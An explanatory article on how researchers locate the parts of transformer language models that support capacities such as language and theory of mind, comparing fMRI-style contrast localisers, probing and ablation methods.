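# Finding the parts of a neural network that support a capacity, and deciding whether they are dedicated to it

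## What it means to say that one part of a network supports a capacity

Functional localisation is the search for the parts of a system that carry out a particular function. Neuroscientists have long used it to study the brain, and researchers now also apply it to large language models, the neural networks that produce the text in chatbots. They look for the parts of a model that support capacities such as grammar, arithmetic or theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others. A capacity is an ability that shows across many tasks. Success on one test does not establish a capacity, since a model can pass a single quiz about beliefs by picking up on the wording of the questions.

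Researchers typically compare a network's activity on a task that uses the capacity with its activity on a control task that does not. They then disable the parts that stand out and record which abilities fail. They often report the result as "this part does X", which can mean that the part is active during X, that the network fails at X without it, or that disabling it impairs only X. Each reading needs different evidence. To tell them apart, one has to know what counts as a part of a language model and where the method of comparing and disabling comes from.

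### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each containing two layers. LLaMA-3-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 blocks and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

The attention layer moves information between tokens, using several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a score for that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses these as weights to average vectors derived from those tokens. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) uses the example "the keys on the cabinet", where the next word should be "are" because the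 subject is plural. A head that gives a large proportion to "keys" while the model processes "cabinet" can carry the information that the subject is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb.

The feed-forward layer (also called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) works on each token's vector separately. It usually has several times as many neurons as the vector has entries. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries and passes it through a nonlinear function. The result sets how much of a fixed vector the neuron adds to the layer's output.

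Neither layer overwrites the token's vector. Each adds to it, so that the vector after block $\ell$ is

$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \sum_h a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell$$

where $a_{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in that block and $m_\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward layer. This running sum is known as the residual stream. It follows, as Hanna and colleagues note, that the input to any component is the sum of the outputs of the components before it. After the last block, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

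The numbers in this description are either weights or activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The model computes the activations anew for each input. These are the entries of the vectors, the outputs of the heads, and the activity of the neurons. A researcher can therefore replace an activation with the value it takes on another input, which isn't possible for a weight because its value doesn't depend on the input.

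A component here means any part of a network that a researcher can single out and alter. Five kinds appear in the literature.

| Component | What it is | What setting it to zero removes |
|---|---|---|
| Block-output unit | One entry of the running sum after a given block | Everything that earlier layers added to that entry; later layers can add to it again |
| Feed-forward neuron | One neuron inside a feed-forward layer | That neuron's contribution to all entries |
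| Attention head | One of the parallel parts of an attention layer | The information that the head moved between tokens |
| Weight | One fixed number | One connection, on every input |
| Subspace | A set of directions in a layer's activity, each a weighted mix of many units | The activity along those directions only; the same units keep the rest of theirs |

Findings about one sort of part do not translate directly into findings about another. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) study block-output units, of which LLaMA-3-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072. These units are not separate devices, because a unit after block 20 holds the sum of what forty layers have added to one entry, and the same entry after block 21 holds that sum plus two more layers' contributions. Zeroing a unit therefore interferes with the work of many heads and neurons at once, whereas zeroing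 a single head removes one contribution to every entry and leaves the other contributions in place. So if one team reports that 1% of block-output units matter for a capacity and another reports that a dozen heads do, those results alone do not show whether the teams agree. Subspaces raise a further difficulty because networks can represent more features than they have units by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

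### Where the contrast comes from

The comparison of a task with a control comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. A scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each covering hundreds of thousands of neurons. Areas with the same function lie in somewhat different places in different people, so averaging many brains voxel by voxel blurs the differences between neighbouring areas.

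Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, defended the functional localiser, a way to identify a brain region separately in each person. Each person first does two short tasks that differ in the capacity of interest. The voxels that respond more to one task than to the other become that person's region. The researchers then test their hypotheses about the region on separate data, because noise that helped a voxel pass the selection would otherwise also inflate its measured response. Saxe and colleagues also warned that a name such as "face area" "is a tool, not a conclusion".

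For language, Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010), in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, contrasted sentences ("the dog chased the cat all day long") with strings of pronounceable nonwords ("boker desh he the driles ler..."). The two differ in word meaning and in how words combine, but sentences are also more interesting, so a stronger response to them might merely reflect alertness. In a second experiment, participants also had to remember the items, which is harder for nonwords and should draw more attention to them. The activity looked much the same. Across three experiments with 37 participants, the team found 13 candidate regions, each present in at least 80% of individuals.

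Later work narrowed the core of this language network to areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left side in most people. The 2024 review *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev) reports that these areas respond at least twice as strongly to language as to any other task tested, including music, arithmetic and theory of mind.

The localiser for theory of mind needs a more carefully designed control, because stories about people's beliefs differ from most other stories in several ways: they contain people, and they require the reader to keep track of something false. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, dealt with the second problem by pairing two kinds of story. In a false-belief story, John tells Emily that he has a Porsche. His car is really a Ford, but Emily knows nothing about cars and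 believes him. The reader is asked whether Emily will think the car is a Porsche or a Ford when she sees it. In a false-photograph story, someone photographs an apple hanging on a branch, and the wind blows the apple to the ground while the film develops. The reader is asked whether the developed photograph shows the apple on the ground or on the branch. Both questions are about a representation that does not match the facts, but only in the false-belief story is that representation in someone's mind.

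The temporo-parietal junction, a region on each side of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, responded more to the belief stories than to the photograph stories. Difficulty probably doesn't explain this, because participants took longer to answer the photograph questions (2.8 seconds against 2.6). For the seven people who took part in both of the study's experiments, Saxe and Kanwisher located the region using the first experiment's stories and measured its response to the second's. Its signal rose by 1.6% for false beliefs and 0.7% for false photographs. To test whether the presence of a person in a story was enough to produce the response, they added stories that described only people's looks. The region responded no more to these than to descriptions of objects.

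The contrast became standard, and the meta-analysis *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* lists 15 studies that used it. It also takes little time to run. Most participants in *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* read ten stories of each kind in under nine minutes.

The selectivity of both networks is disputed. Mitchell, in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, rejected the claim outright, and Saxe and Kanwisher had themselves noted that attention tasks change activity nearby, perhaps in the same tissue or perhaps in a neighbouring patch. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, call the language localiser circular because it defines the network by its response to language and then finds it selective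 for language. That seems only partly right. Choosing voxels that respond more to sentences than to nonwords does guarantee a stronger response to sentences, but it does not guarantee the interesting result, which is that those voxels do not respond during arithmetic or music.

Friston and Henson (2006), in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, pointed out that a study of one selected region cannot show that other regions lack the same response. They also doubted that a region's selectivity stays constant from one task to another. In a language model, researchers can easily address the first problem by recording every unit, but the second applies there just as much.

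### Damage and dissociation

A brain region can respond during a task even if the brain doesn't use it for that task. For example, judging the meaning of pictures activates the language network somewhat, yet people with severe aphasia (loss of language after brain damage) do the task without impairment. Based on this evidence from brain damage, Fedorenko and colleagues conclude in their review that such a weak response may be a by-product.

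When damage impairs one task and spares another, neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation. For example, patients with aphasia whose injuries fall mainly within the language areas lose much of their language but keep their arithmetic, general reasoning and theory of mind. A single dissociation is weak evidence that two tasks depend on different systems, because the spared task may be easier, and a damaged system that serves both could still perform the easier one.

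A double dissociation partly answers this objection. In a double dissociation, damage to one component impairs task A more than task B, and damage to another impairs B more than A. Memory research provides an example. Patients with amnesia recall and recognise words poorly, yet they still process a word more efficiently when they have met it recently, an effect known as priming. This could be because priming uses a separate memory system, or because it uses the same system but demands less of it. *Double Dissociation Between Memory Systems Underlying Explicit and Implicit Memory* describes a patient with the opposite profile, who had an injury to the right occipital lobe, intact explicit memory (recall and recognition) and impaired priming. If priming only demanded less of the same system, an injury that impairs priming should impair recall as well.

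Even this pattern doesn't prove that there are separate modules. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, argues that this conclusion is an inference to the best explanation among several, and that work on artificial neural networks has added more alternatives. The term is also used more loosely. Saxe and Kanwisher wrote that their region was "doubly dissociated" from a nearby one that responds more to pictures of bodies, but they had damaged neither region and meant that the two respond to different things.

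Brain injuries make poor experiments. Stroke damage doesn't follow functional boundaries, and hardly any patient had a localiser scan beforehand. In a language model, a researcher can ablate (disable) exactly the chosen components, then restore them and try another set. This is much of the appeal of applying the method to language models.

### Five claims in one sentence

"This part does X" can mean, first, that the part *responds* to X. Contrast tasks provide evidence of this by measuring selectivity, which is how much more strongly a component responds to the target condition than to the control. The measure is only as good as the match between the two conditions, and it does not show whether the network uses the response.

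Saying that a part supports X can also mean that X *needs* the part. Researchers test this by ablating the part and comparing the harm with that from a control ablation, which disables a different set of the same size. A part may be needed even if it doesn't respond selectively to X. For example, a unit that is equally active on sentences and nonwords won't stand out in a contrast between them, but later layers may rely on it for every sentence. A part that normally helps carry out X may also not be needed, because other parts can take over when it is disabled. People usually recover quickly from small injuries to the language areas, which Fedorenko and colleagues interpret as a sign of redundancy.

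Saying that a part supports a capacity can also mean that the part *suffices* for it. To test this, researchers keep the part, disable or corrupt everything outside it, and check whether the behaviour survives. A small part of the network's computation that passes this test is called a circuit. Hanna and colleagues stress that ablating a component can show that it is necessary, but not that the researcher has found everything the task requires. Drijvers, Small and Skipper make the same point with a thought experiment in which the brain's language network is cut out, kept alive in a vat and fed text. They think it would no longer understand. A part can also suffice without being necessary. If a network contains two copies of a mechanism, each suffices, so the network can lose either one and keep the capacity. The whole network trivially suffices for everything it can do, so the result is informative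 only when the part is small.

A much stronger reading is that *only* X needs the part. To support it, researchers have to measure other capacities after the same ablation. Specificity is how far the damage harms the target capacity while sparing the rest. A double dissociation strengthens the case by making it less likely that the spared tasks were merely easy. The evidence can't fully establish "only", because no one can test every capacity. A component therefore counts as dedicated if only one of the capacities *tested* depends on it. A component that helps identify the words in a sentence would not be dedicated to theory of mind, however badly the model answered belief questions without it.

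Finally, some people mean that the part can be *separated* from the rest, meaning that it interacts little with the rest of the network and that one could remove or alter it without changing how everything else works. Philosophers have proposed stricter criteria for such modules. The relevant evidence includes how far the parts behind different tasks overlap, whether the part found for one task can perform another, and how much more strongly components interact within the part than across its boundary. In the brain, activity in the language areas rises and falls together so reliably that Cory Shain and Evelina Fedorenko could identify the network from activity while people rested or listened to music, as Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences reports in *Potential language-specific brain network identified*. Separation is harder to establish in a transformer because every layer takes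 its input from the same running sum and adds its output back to it.

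## Evidence from contrast tasks: which units respond

The easiest claim to test is that part of a network *responds* to a capacity, because testing it only requires recording activity. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this for language by applying the localiser that neuroscientists use to block-output units, and later studies of social reasoning build on their procedure.

### The localiser step by step

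The stimuli are 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words. The model processes each one separately, and the researchers record every unit's activity at the last token, where the attention layers can bring in information from all the earlier tokens. This gives each unit one value per stimulus.

A Welch t-test then compares the two lists, one unit at a time:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_T - \bar{x}_C}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_T^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{s_C^2}{n_C}}}$$

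Here $\bar{x}_T$ and $\bar{x}_C$ are the unit's mean activity in the target and control conditions, $s_T^2$ and $s_C^2$ are the variances, and $n_T$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of stimuli. The denominator estimates how much the difference between the means would vary across new samples of the same kinds of stimuli. Welch's version of the test does not assume equal variances.

Suppose a unit averages 1.10 on sentences (standard deviation 0.80) and 0.70 on non-words (standard deviation 0.60). The difference is 0.40 and its standard error is $\sqrt{0.64/240 + 0.36/240} \approx 0.065$, so $t \approx 6.2$. A unit with the same average response to both would produce a value this far from zero about once in a billion tests.

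The last step is to rank all the units by t and keep the top 1%. In LLaMA-3-8B that is 1,311 of the 131,072 units. AlKhamissi and colleagues call this set the model's "language network".

The t-value measures how reliably a unit distinguishes the conditions, not how strongly. A unit whose means differ by only 0.05, but whose standard deviation is also 0.05 in both conditions, gets a t of about 11 and ranks well above the invented unit. The 1,311 units may also reflect far fewer separate signals, because each block only adds to the running sum, so the same entry can easily make the list at several depths.

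### Choices that change the list

A researcher has to decide which tokens to measure. For theory of mind and arithmetic, AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged each unit's activity over all the tokens of the prompt instead of using only the last one. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, also averaged. Averaging dilutes brief responses. Suppose a unit's activity rises by 2 for the ten tokens of a 100-token story where a character's belief becomes false. Its average rises by only 0.2, so a unit that is slightly more active throughout any story about people could easily outrank it.

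Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, measured activity at the last token before the model answers. By that point the model must have the result of any reasoning about beliefs. But the activity there also reflects the word the model is about to produce, so the two conditions should call for similar kinds of answer.

The sign of the activity also matters, because an entry of the running sum can be negative. A unit with an activity of −0.2 on non-words and −3.0 on sentences clearly responds to sentences, but its t-value is strongly negative, so a ranking by signed t puts it at the bottom. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), which applies the localiser to grammar, avoids this by taking the absolute value of the activity before the test. Tsvilodub and colleagues instead ranked units by the absolute value of t, which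 also admits units that respond more to the control than to the target.

Jamaa and colleagues kept the sign of the t-values and compared against a "bottom" set with the lowest values, which they describe as the least activated units. This description is misleading because the units with the lowest t-values are the ones that most reliably respond more strongly to the control condition, in this case stories about outdated photographs. Units that don't distinguish the conditions have t-values near zero and fall in the middle of the ranking, which is where Tsvilodub and colleagues drew their comparison set from.

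A fixed cut-off such as the top 1% always selects some units, even if none has a real preference. In a network with no such preferences, about 6,550 of 131,072 units would still differ significantly by chance at the usual 5% level, half of them in the direction of the target. The top 1% would all be there by chance. Researchers can guard against this by correcting for the number of tests. The strictest common correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of units, giving a threshold of about 0.0000004, which the invented unit would pass. A milder correction limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected units.

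AlKhamissi and colleagues used the milder correction when they measured how selective each layer is, but chose the language network by rank alone. Tsvilodub and colleagues required each unit to be significant after correction and kept at most 1% of units. With their strictest localiser, fewer than 1% often qualified.

Real preferences are easier to distinguish from chance differences when there are more stimuli. The standard theory-of-mind localiser, which AlKhamissi and colleagues and Jamaa and colleagues both used, has only ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories. With ten stimuli per condition, the invented unit's t-value drops from 6.2 to about 1.3. By chance alone, one unit in a hundred would reach about 2.6. In a large model, a unit with a real but moderate preference would therefore rank below more than a thousand units with no preference.

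Ten stories are enough to find the network in a human brain with fMRI, but they may not be enough for a language model. fMRI measurements are noisy, so repeating the same story helps. A language model produces the same activity every time it processes the same text, so the variance in the formula comes entirely from differences between the stories, and only more stories can reduce its effect. AlKhamissi and colleagues noticed that their theory-of-mind units were scattered across the layers, while the language and arithmetic units were clustered, and suggested that the small number of stories was the reason. One would expect such scatter if many of the units had been selected by chance.

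To get more material, Tsvilodub and colleagues had GPT-5 generate 100 new stories for each condition, 1,400 in all, based on stories from four fMRI studies. They then cross-validated their localisers on 20 language models. They chose units using 90% of the stimuli and tested whether those units distinguished the conditions in the remaining 10%. They did this for ten different splits, and most of the localisers passed in at least eight.

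This check rules out sets of units that were all selected by chance. It doesn't show that the units respond to mental states, because a flaw in the contrast is present in the held-out stories too. If every belief story contains a person's name and no photograph story does, units that respond to names will pass the check on every split.

### Requiring a unit to pass every comparison

One way to catch such units is to use several target and control conditions. The simple rule then pools all the target stimuli, pools all the control stimuli, and computes one t-value for each unit. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried a stricter conjunctive rule from neuroimaging, which compares every target condition with every control condition and keeps the smallest result:

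$$m_i = \min_{j,k}\; t_i\big(T_j, C_k\big)$$

where $t_i(T_j, C_k)$ is unit $i$'s t-value for target condition $j$ against control condition $k$. If the smallest value is large and positive, the unit responds more to every kind of target than to every kind of control.

In a hypothetical contrast task, the two target conditions are stories about false beliefs and stories about desires, and the two controls are stories about outdated photographs and descriptions of people. Each condition has 100 stimuli, and each unit's activity has a standard deviation of 1 within each condition. One unit responds to mental states and another to the presence of a person.

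| | Mental-state unit | Person unit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activity, false beliefs | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean activity, desires | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Mean activity, photographs | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean activity, descriptions of people | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Simple rule: pooled t | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Conjunctive rule: smallest t | 5.7 | 0.7 |

The simple rule barely distinguishes the two units. The person unit passes because the photograph stories lower the average of the pooled controls. When the conjunctive rule compares belief stories with descriptions of people, the difference is 0.1 and the denominator is $\sqrt{1/100 + 1/100} \approx 0.14$, so the ratio is about 0.7 and the unit fails.

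Ranking units by the absolute value of $m_i$ can undo this advantage. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe ranking them this way, as they do under the simple rule. Suppose the person unit responded even more to descriptions of people, with a mean of 3.0. Its smallest t would be −7.1, and by absolute value it would outrank the mental-state unit. The conjunctive rule works as intended only if one keeps the sign of $m_i$ and accepts only positive values.

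The share of units that both rules selected was 0.50 for the localiser based on beliefs and 0.66 for one based on irony and deceit. The conjunctive sets were also less stable, and distinguished the conditions in only five to seven of the ten splits. Some loss of stability is expected, because each comparison uses fewer stimuli and the smallest of several noisy values is also noisy.

### What the control leaves in

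The conjunctive rule helps only if at least one control contains the feature the researcher wants to exclude. A contrast finds units that respond to any reliable difference between the two sets of stimuli. If a researcher attributes the result to the wrong difference, the statistics will not reveal the mistake.

The false-photograph stories control for outdated representations, but only the belief stories have characters, so the belief stories contain more personal names and pronouns, and more verbs such as "thinks". Neither AlKhamissi and colleagues nor Jamaa and colleagues added Saxe and Kanwisher's descriptions of people as a further control, so their theory-of-mind units could include units that respond to names.

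A subtler problem is that a belief story can require a model to track objects when its control does not. In one story from Tsvilodub and colleagues, Tom drops his keys in a bowl and goes for a run, and Mia moves them to a drawer. To say where Tom will look first, the model has to keep track of where the keys were and who was present when they moved. In the matching control, a printed bus schedule still shows the old departure time for Route 9, and nothing changes place. The units that respond more to the belief story may therefore track objects. Consistent with this, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that disabling their theory-of-mind units often impaired object tracking about as much as social reasoning.

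The difficulty of a problem is hard to separate from its content. To find units for demanding reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted hard and easy arithmetic, as neuroscientists do to locate the multiple-demand network, a set of brain areas that respond to effort in many kinds of task. The hard problems added or subtracted two numbers between 100 and 200, and the easy ones used numbers between 1 and 20. A unit that responds only to three-digit numbers would therefore be counted as a reasoning unit. A better contrast would keep the numbers the same size and vary only whether the sum requires carrying, for example 147 + 168 against 143 + 125.

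Input length is a problem even in the language localiser. Tokenisers usually split an invented word into more tokens than a common one, so a string of twelve non-words makes a longer input than a twelve-word sentence. AlKhamissi and colleagues truncate every stimulus to at most twelve tokens. This equalises the lengths, but it probably also means the model processes most of each sentence and only the first few non-words of each string, sometimes stopping partway through one.

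The best-matched contrast in these studies uses the same story in both conditions and changes only the question. In an example from Tsvilodub and colleagues, Nora has 20 euros to divide and means to offer Ben half, but a glitch turns her offer into 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. In the target condition, the model completes a statement about what Ben believes, either that Nora is trying to cheat him or that a glitch reduced the offer. In the control, it completes a statement about how much money Ben will now have. Because the story is the same, its names, length and events can't explain a difference in how units respond. The two questions may still differ in difficulty, and only the target contains the word "believes".

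New stimuli can also differ in content from the originals. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the generated stories with those from the fMRI studies, using a separate model that turns each text into a vector, and found that one condition had changed. The original descriptions of people covered only physical appearance, while the generated ones covered other aspects too. Tsvilodub and colleagues consider this harmless because the condition still doesn't require theory of mind, but that is true only if the new descriptions leave out what the people think, want and feel.

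### How the selected units respond to other material

Once the units have been chosen, their responses to new conditions can narrow down what they respond to. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave the models four kinds of text that neuroscientists use to separate word meaning from grammar:

| Condition | Word meaning | Grammatical structure |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | yes | yes |
| Scrambled sentences (word lists) | yes | no |
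| Jabberwocky: sentences with invented content words | no | yes |
| Scrambled jabberwocky (non-word lists) | no | no |

The brain's language network responds most strongly to sentences, less to word lists and jabberwocky, and least to non-word lists. The language units, averaged over ten models, showed a similar pattern. They also responded less to arithmetic equations, C++ code and random characters than to sentences. Randomly chosen units responded differently, so the pattern isn't a general property of the models.

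As in the brain, the units were selected because they responded more to sentences than to non-words, so finding that preference again in new stimuli confirms only that the selection was not due to chance. The selection did not guarantee that responses to word lists and jabberwocky would be intermediate, or that the response to code would be weak. The weak response to code is also evidence against the explanation that the units simply track how predictable a text is, because code is often highly predictable to a language model. The units may still be responding to how closely a text resembles ordinary English prose.

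An average over many units also doesn't show what individual units do. Suppose half of the selected units responded only to word meaning and the other half only to grammar. Sentences would activate both halves, word lists only the first, jabberwocky only the second, and non-word lists neither. The average would match the brain's pattern even though no single unit did, and the two halves could be separate mechanisms.

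AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested whether the units' activity predicts activity in the human language network. They fitted a regression from the activity of a set of units to fMRI responses to the same sentences, then measured how well it predicted responses to sentences left out of the fit. With very small sets (0.03% of units, about 40 in an 8-billion-parameter model), the language units predicted brain activity better than random units in both fMRI datasets. With 1% of units, the size of the language network, the advantage was no longer statistically significant in either dataset. A thousand randomly chosen units apparently carry enough information about a sentence to predict the brain's response nearly as well.

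For theory of mind, the localiser that Tsvilodub and colleagues based on false beliefs selected units in the middle and late layers, while the one based on irony and deceit selected units mostly in the last few. The pattern looked similar in models of different sizes. In the human studies that supplied the material, both kinds of task engaged the theory-of-mind network. In the models, which units are identified as responding to mental states depends on which mental states the stories are about, or on what else differs between the tasks. One such difference is that the model had to judge the utterance in the irony localiser, such as whether it was literal or deceitful, but had to complete a statement in the others.

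### From response to use

Years before anyone applied brain localisers to language models, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether the more selective units in an image classifier were also more important to its accuracy. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, they measured how much more strongly each unit responded to one class of image than to the others, then disabled units one at a time. A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much the network's accuracy fell without it.

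Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed this for overall accuracy but found that selectivity did help to predict damage to individual classes. Disabling one unit barely changed overall accuracy, yet it could make the network much worse at recognizing a few classes. The two results are compatible because a large loss in three classes has little effect on an average over a thousand. Whether selectivity predicts importance therefore depends partly on how one measures the damage.

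Probes have a related limitation. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the network's activity. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activity contains information about the property, but the network may not use it. For instance, a probe could probably detect from a model's activity whether a story mentions someone called Emily, even when her name has no bearing on the answer. *Amnesic Probing* (2021), by Elazar and colleagues, removed linguistic properties from a model's representations of sentences. According to the summary in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), by Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, how well a probe could detect a property did not track how much the model's behaviour depended on it.

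Kadir and colleagues made the comparison for single neurons in five recent language models from the Qwen and Gemma families. By "neuron" they mean one entry of an attention head's output. The prompt contained a record with a website's name and its IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet), and the model had to copy one of them. In each model, they first found between one and nine heads that the task depends on, and then ranked the neurons inside those heads in two ways.

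The causal ranking sets a neuron to zero and measures how much the probability of the correct answer falls. The correlational ranking never alters the model. It divides a neuron's activity into eight equally filled bins and computes the information gain:

$$IG = H(Y) - \sum_b P(b)\, H(Y \mid b)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about whether a prompt asks for the website data or is an ordinary question, and $H(Y \mid b)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the neuron's activity falls in bin $b$. If half the prompts are of each kind, $H(Y)$ is one bit. If a neuron's four upper bins contain only website prompts and its four lower bins contain only ordinary ones, knowing the bin removes all the uncertainty, so the neuron scores one bit.

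The two rankings put the same neuron first in only one of the five models. Kadir and colleagues also built a detector from the top causal neuron's activity and measured its AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen website prompt above a randomly chosen prompt of another kind (0.5 is chance).

| Model | Top neuron in the two rankings | Detector AUC, original data source | Detector AUC, independent data |
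|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head, different neuron | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head, different neuron | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head, different neuron | 0.969 | 0.463 |

In Qwen3-8B, the neuron that mattered most for the answer distinguished the prompts no better than a randomly chosen neuron. In Qwen3.5-4B, the two rankings of neurons agreed and the detector was perfect on the original source, but its performance fell almost to chance on internet records from another source. Detectors that used the full output of the selected heads still had an AUC of at least 0.971 on those records, so the information seems to be spread over many neurons in each head.

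The rankings may disagree partly because of the contrast. The ordinary prompts in the correlational ranking were sums such as 67 + 14 with no record, so a neuron could score well by responding to the presence of a record or to the wording of the question. Kadir and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that several neurons carry the same signal. Each would then respond clearly, but disabling any one would do little harm. The rankings' agreement on the head means little in Qwen3-8B, where only one head was left to choose from.

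The study also includes a control that exposed a wrong label. Before a final filtering step, Kadir and colleagues trained detectors on 20 heads per model, and these had an AUC of 1.000 on held-out data. They then gave the models the question about the IP address without any record, so there was nothing to retrieve. The detectors still flagged every one of these prompts in all five models, because they were responding to the wording of the question. Filtering out heads that failed a test with related vocabulary solved the problem in the Qwen models but did not reduce it in either Gemma model.

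Ranking units by their effect on the output does not produce a unique list either. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. It scored each neuron by multiplying its activity by the gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if the activity changed slightly. Disabling the neurons that scored highest for Chinese harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but the corresponding result for English did not hold up. The choice of importance measure affected which language appeared to have its own neurons, and how clearly.

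## Evidence from ablation: what a loss of performance shows

An ablation study measures how much worse a network does with a component disabled:

$$\Delta = L(\text{ablated}) - L(\text{intact})$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on a task, which rises as the network gives less probability to the right answers. Many studies report lost accuracy instead. A large $\Delta$ may mean that the network depended on what the component was doing, but it may also mean that whatever replaced the component disrupted the rest of the network.

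### Choosing a replacement

Disabling a component always means replacing its activity with other values, because later layers need a number for every entry. The simplest replacement is zero, which can be very misleading.

Suppose a unit's activity stays between 49.9 and 50.1 on every input. A later neuron adds this activity $u$ to a signal $s$, which is +1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". Training has given the neuron a constant of −50, which cancels the unit out:

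$$z = s + u - 50$$

The network outputs "yes" if $z$ is positive. With $u$ near 50, $z$ is close to $s$ and the network is always right. If a researcher sets $u$ to 0, $z$ becomes −49 or −51 and the network always outputs "no". If "yes" is correct half the time, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although the unit carried no information about the answer. If the researcher sets $u$ to its mean of 50 instead, accuracy stays at 100%.

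Zeroing such a unit in a real transformer would also rescale the other entries of the vector, because most transformers divide the running sum by its overall size before each layer reads it. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, with one at 50 and the others at about 1 or −1. Zeroing the large entry lowers the vector's root mean square from about 1.27 to 1.00, so every other entry reaches the next layer 27% larger.

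*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's value can do damage. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the new value itself, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Zeroing the unit at 50 does damage only through spoofing.

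Resample ablation replaces the component's activity with its activity on a randomly chosen input. The component does produce such values, but they can be wrong for the current input. Suppose a component's activity is +1 when the answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", and the network gives 95% probability to whichever answer the component indicates. The intact network's average loss, the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, is 0.05. With the component fixed at its mean of 0, the network might give each answer 50%, for a loss of 0.69. With resampled values, it gives the right answer 95% half the time and 5% the other half, for an average loss of 1.52. Both replacements remove all the component's information about the answer, so the extra 0.83 is due to spoofing, in which the replacement value indicates the wrong answer.

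Replacing a component's value with its mean can also mislead. In this example the mean is 0, a value the component never takes, and the network may not respond to it with even odds.

Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on a matched input that differs only in the relevant detail. Li and Janson used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the small language model GPT-2-small completes with "John". The matched prompt has the same wording with other names, so the replacement fits the rest of the sentence. Changing names is easy, but it is much harder to change a story so that it no longer calls for reasoning about beliefs and is otherwise the same. Researchers also use this kind of replacement, under the name activation patching, to trace how information moves through a network.

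Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\, L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

$M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction for input $X$, and $M_A(X, a)$ is its prediction when component $A$ is set to $a$. The replacement is the constant $a$ that does the least damage on average. It is the same for every input, so it carries no information about any particular one. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a randomly drawn replacement is a mixture of constants, and a mixture's average damage can't be lower than that of its best member. Any additional damage from zeros, means or resampled values must therefore be spoofing.

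There is no formula for $a^*$, so researchers search for it by gradient descent. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the search starts at the mean, takes at most 1,000 steps, and stops early if the loss on separate data no longer improves.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the task with the two names, for all the attention heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2-small.

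| Method | Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's (median component) | Agreement with counterfactual ablation's ranking of components (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | Average over the task's inputs | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | Value on a random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | Average over the matched inputs | 31.7% | 0.833 |
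| Optimal | Least harmful constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | Value on the matched input | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, nearly 90% of the performance loss from zeroing came from the zero value itself rather than from the missing information. Zeroing also produced the ranking of components least similar to that from counterfactual ablation, so it can mislead about which components matter as well as how much they matter. The comparison covers only one task and one small, old model, and the proportions could be quite different for other tasks or models.

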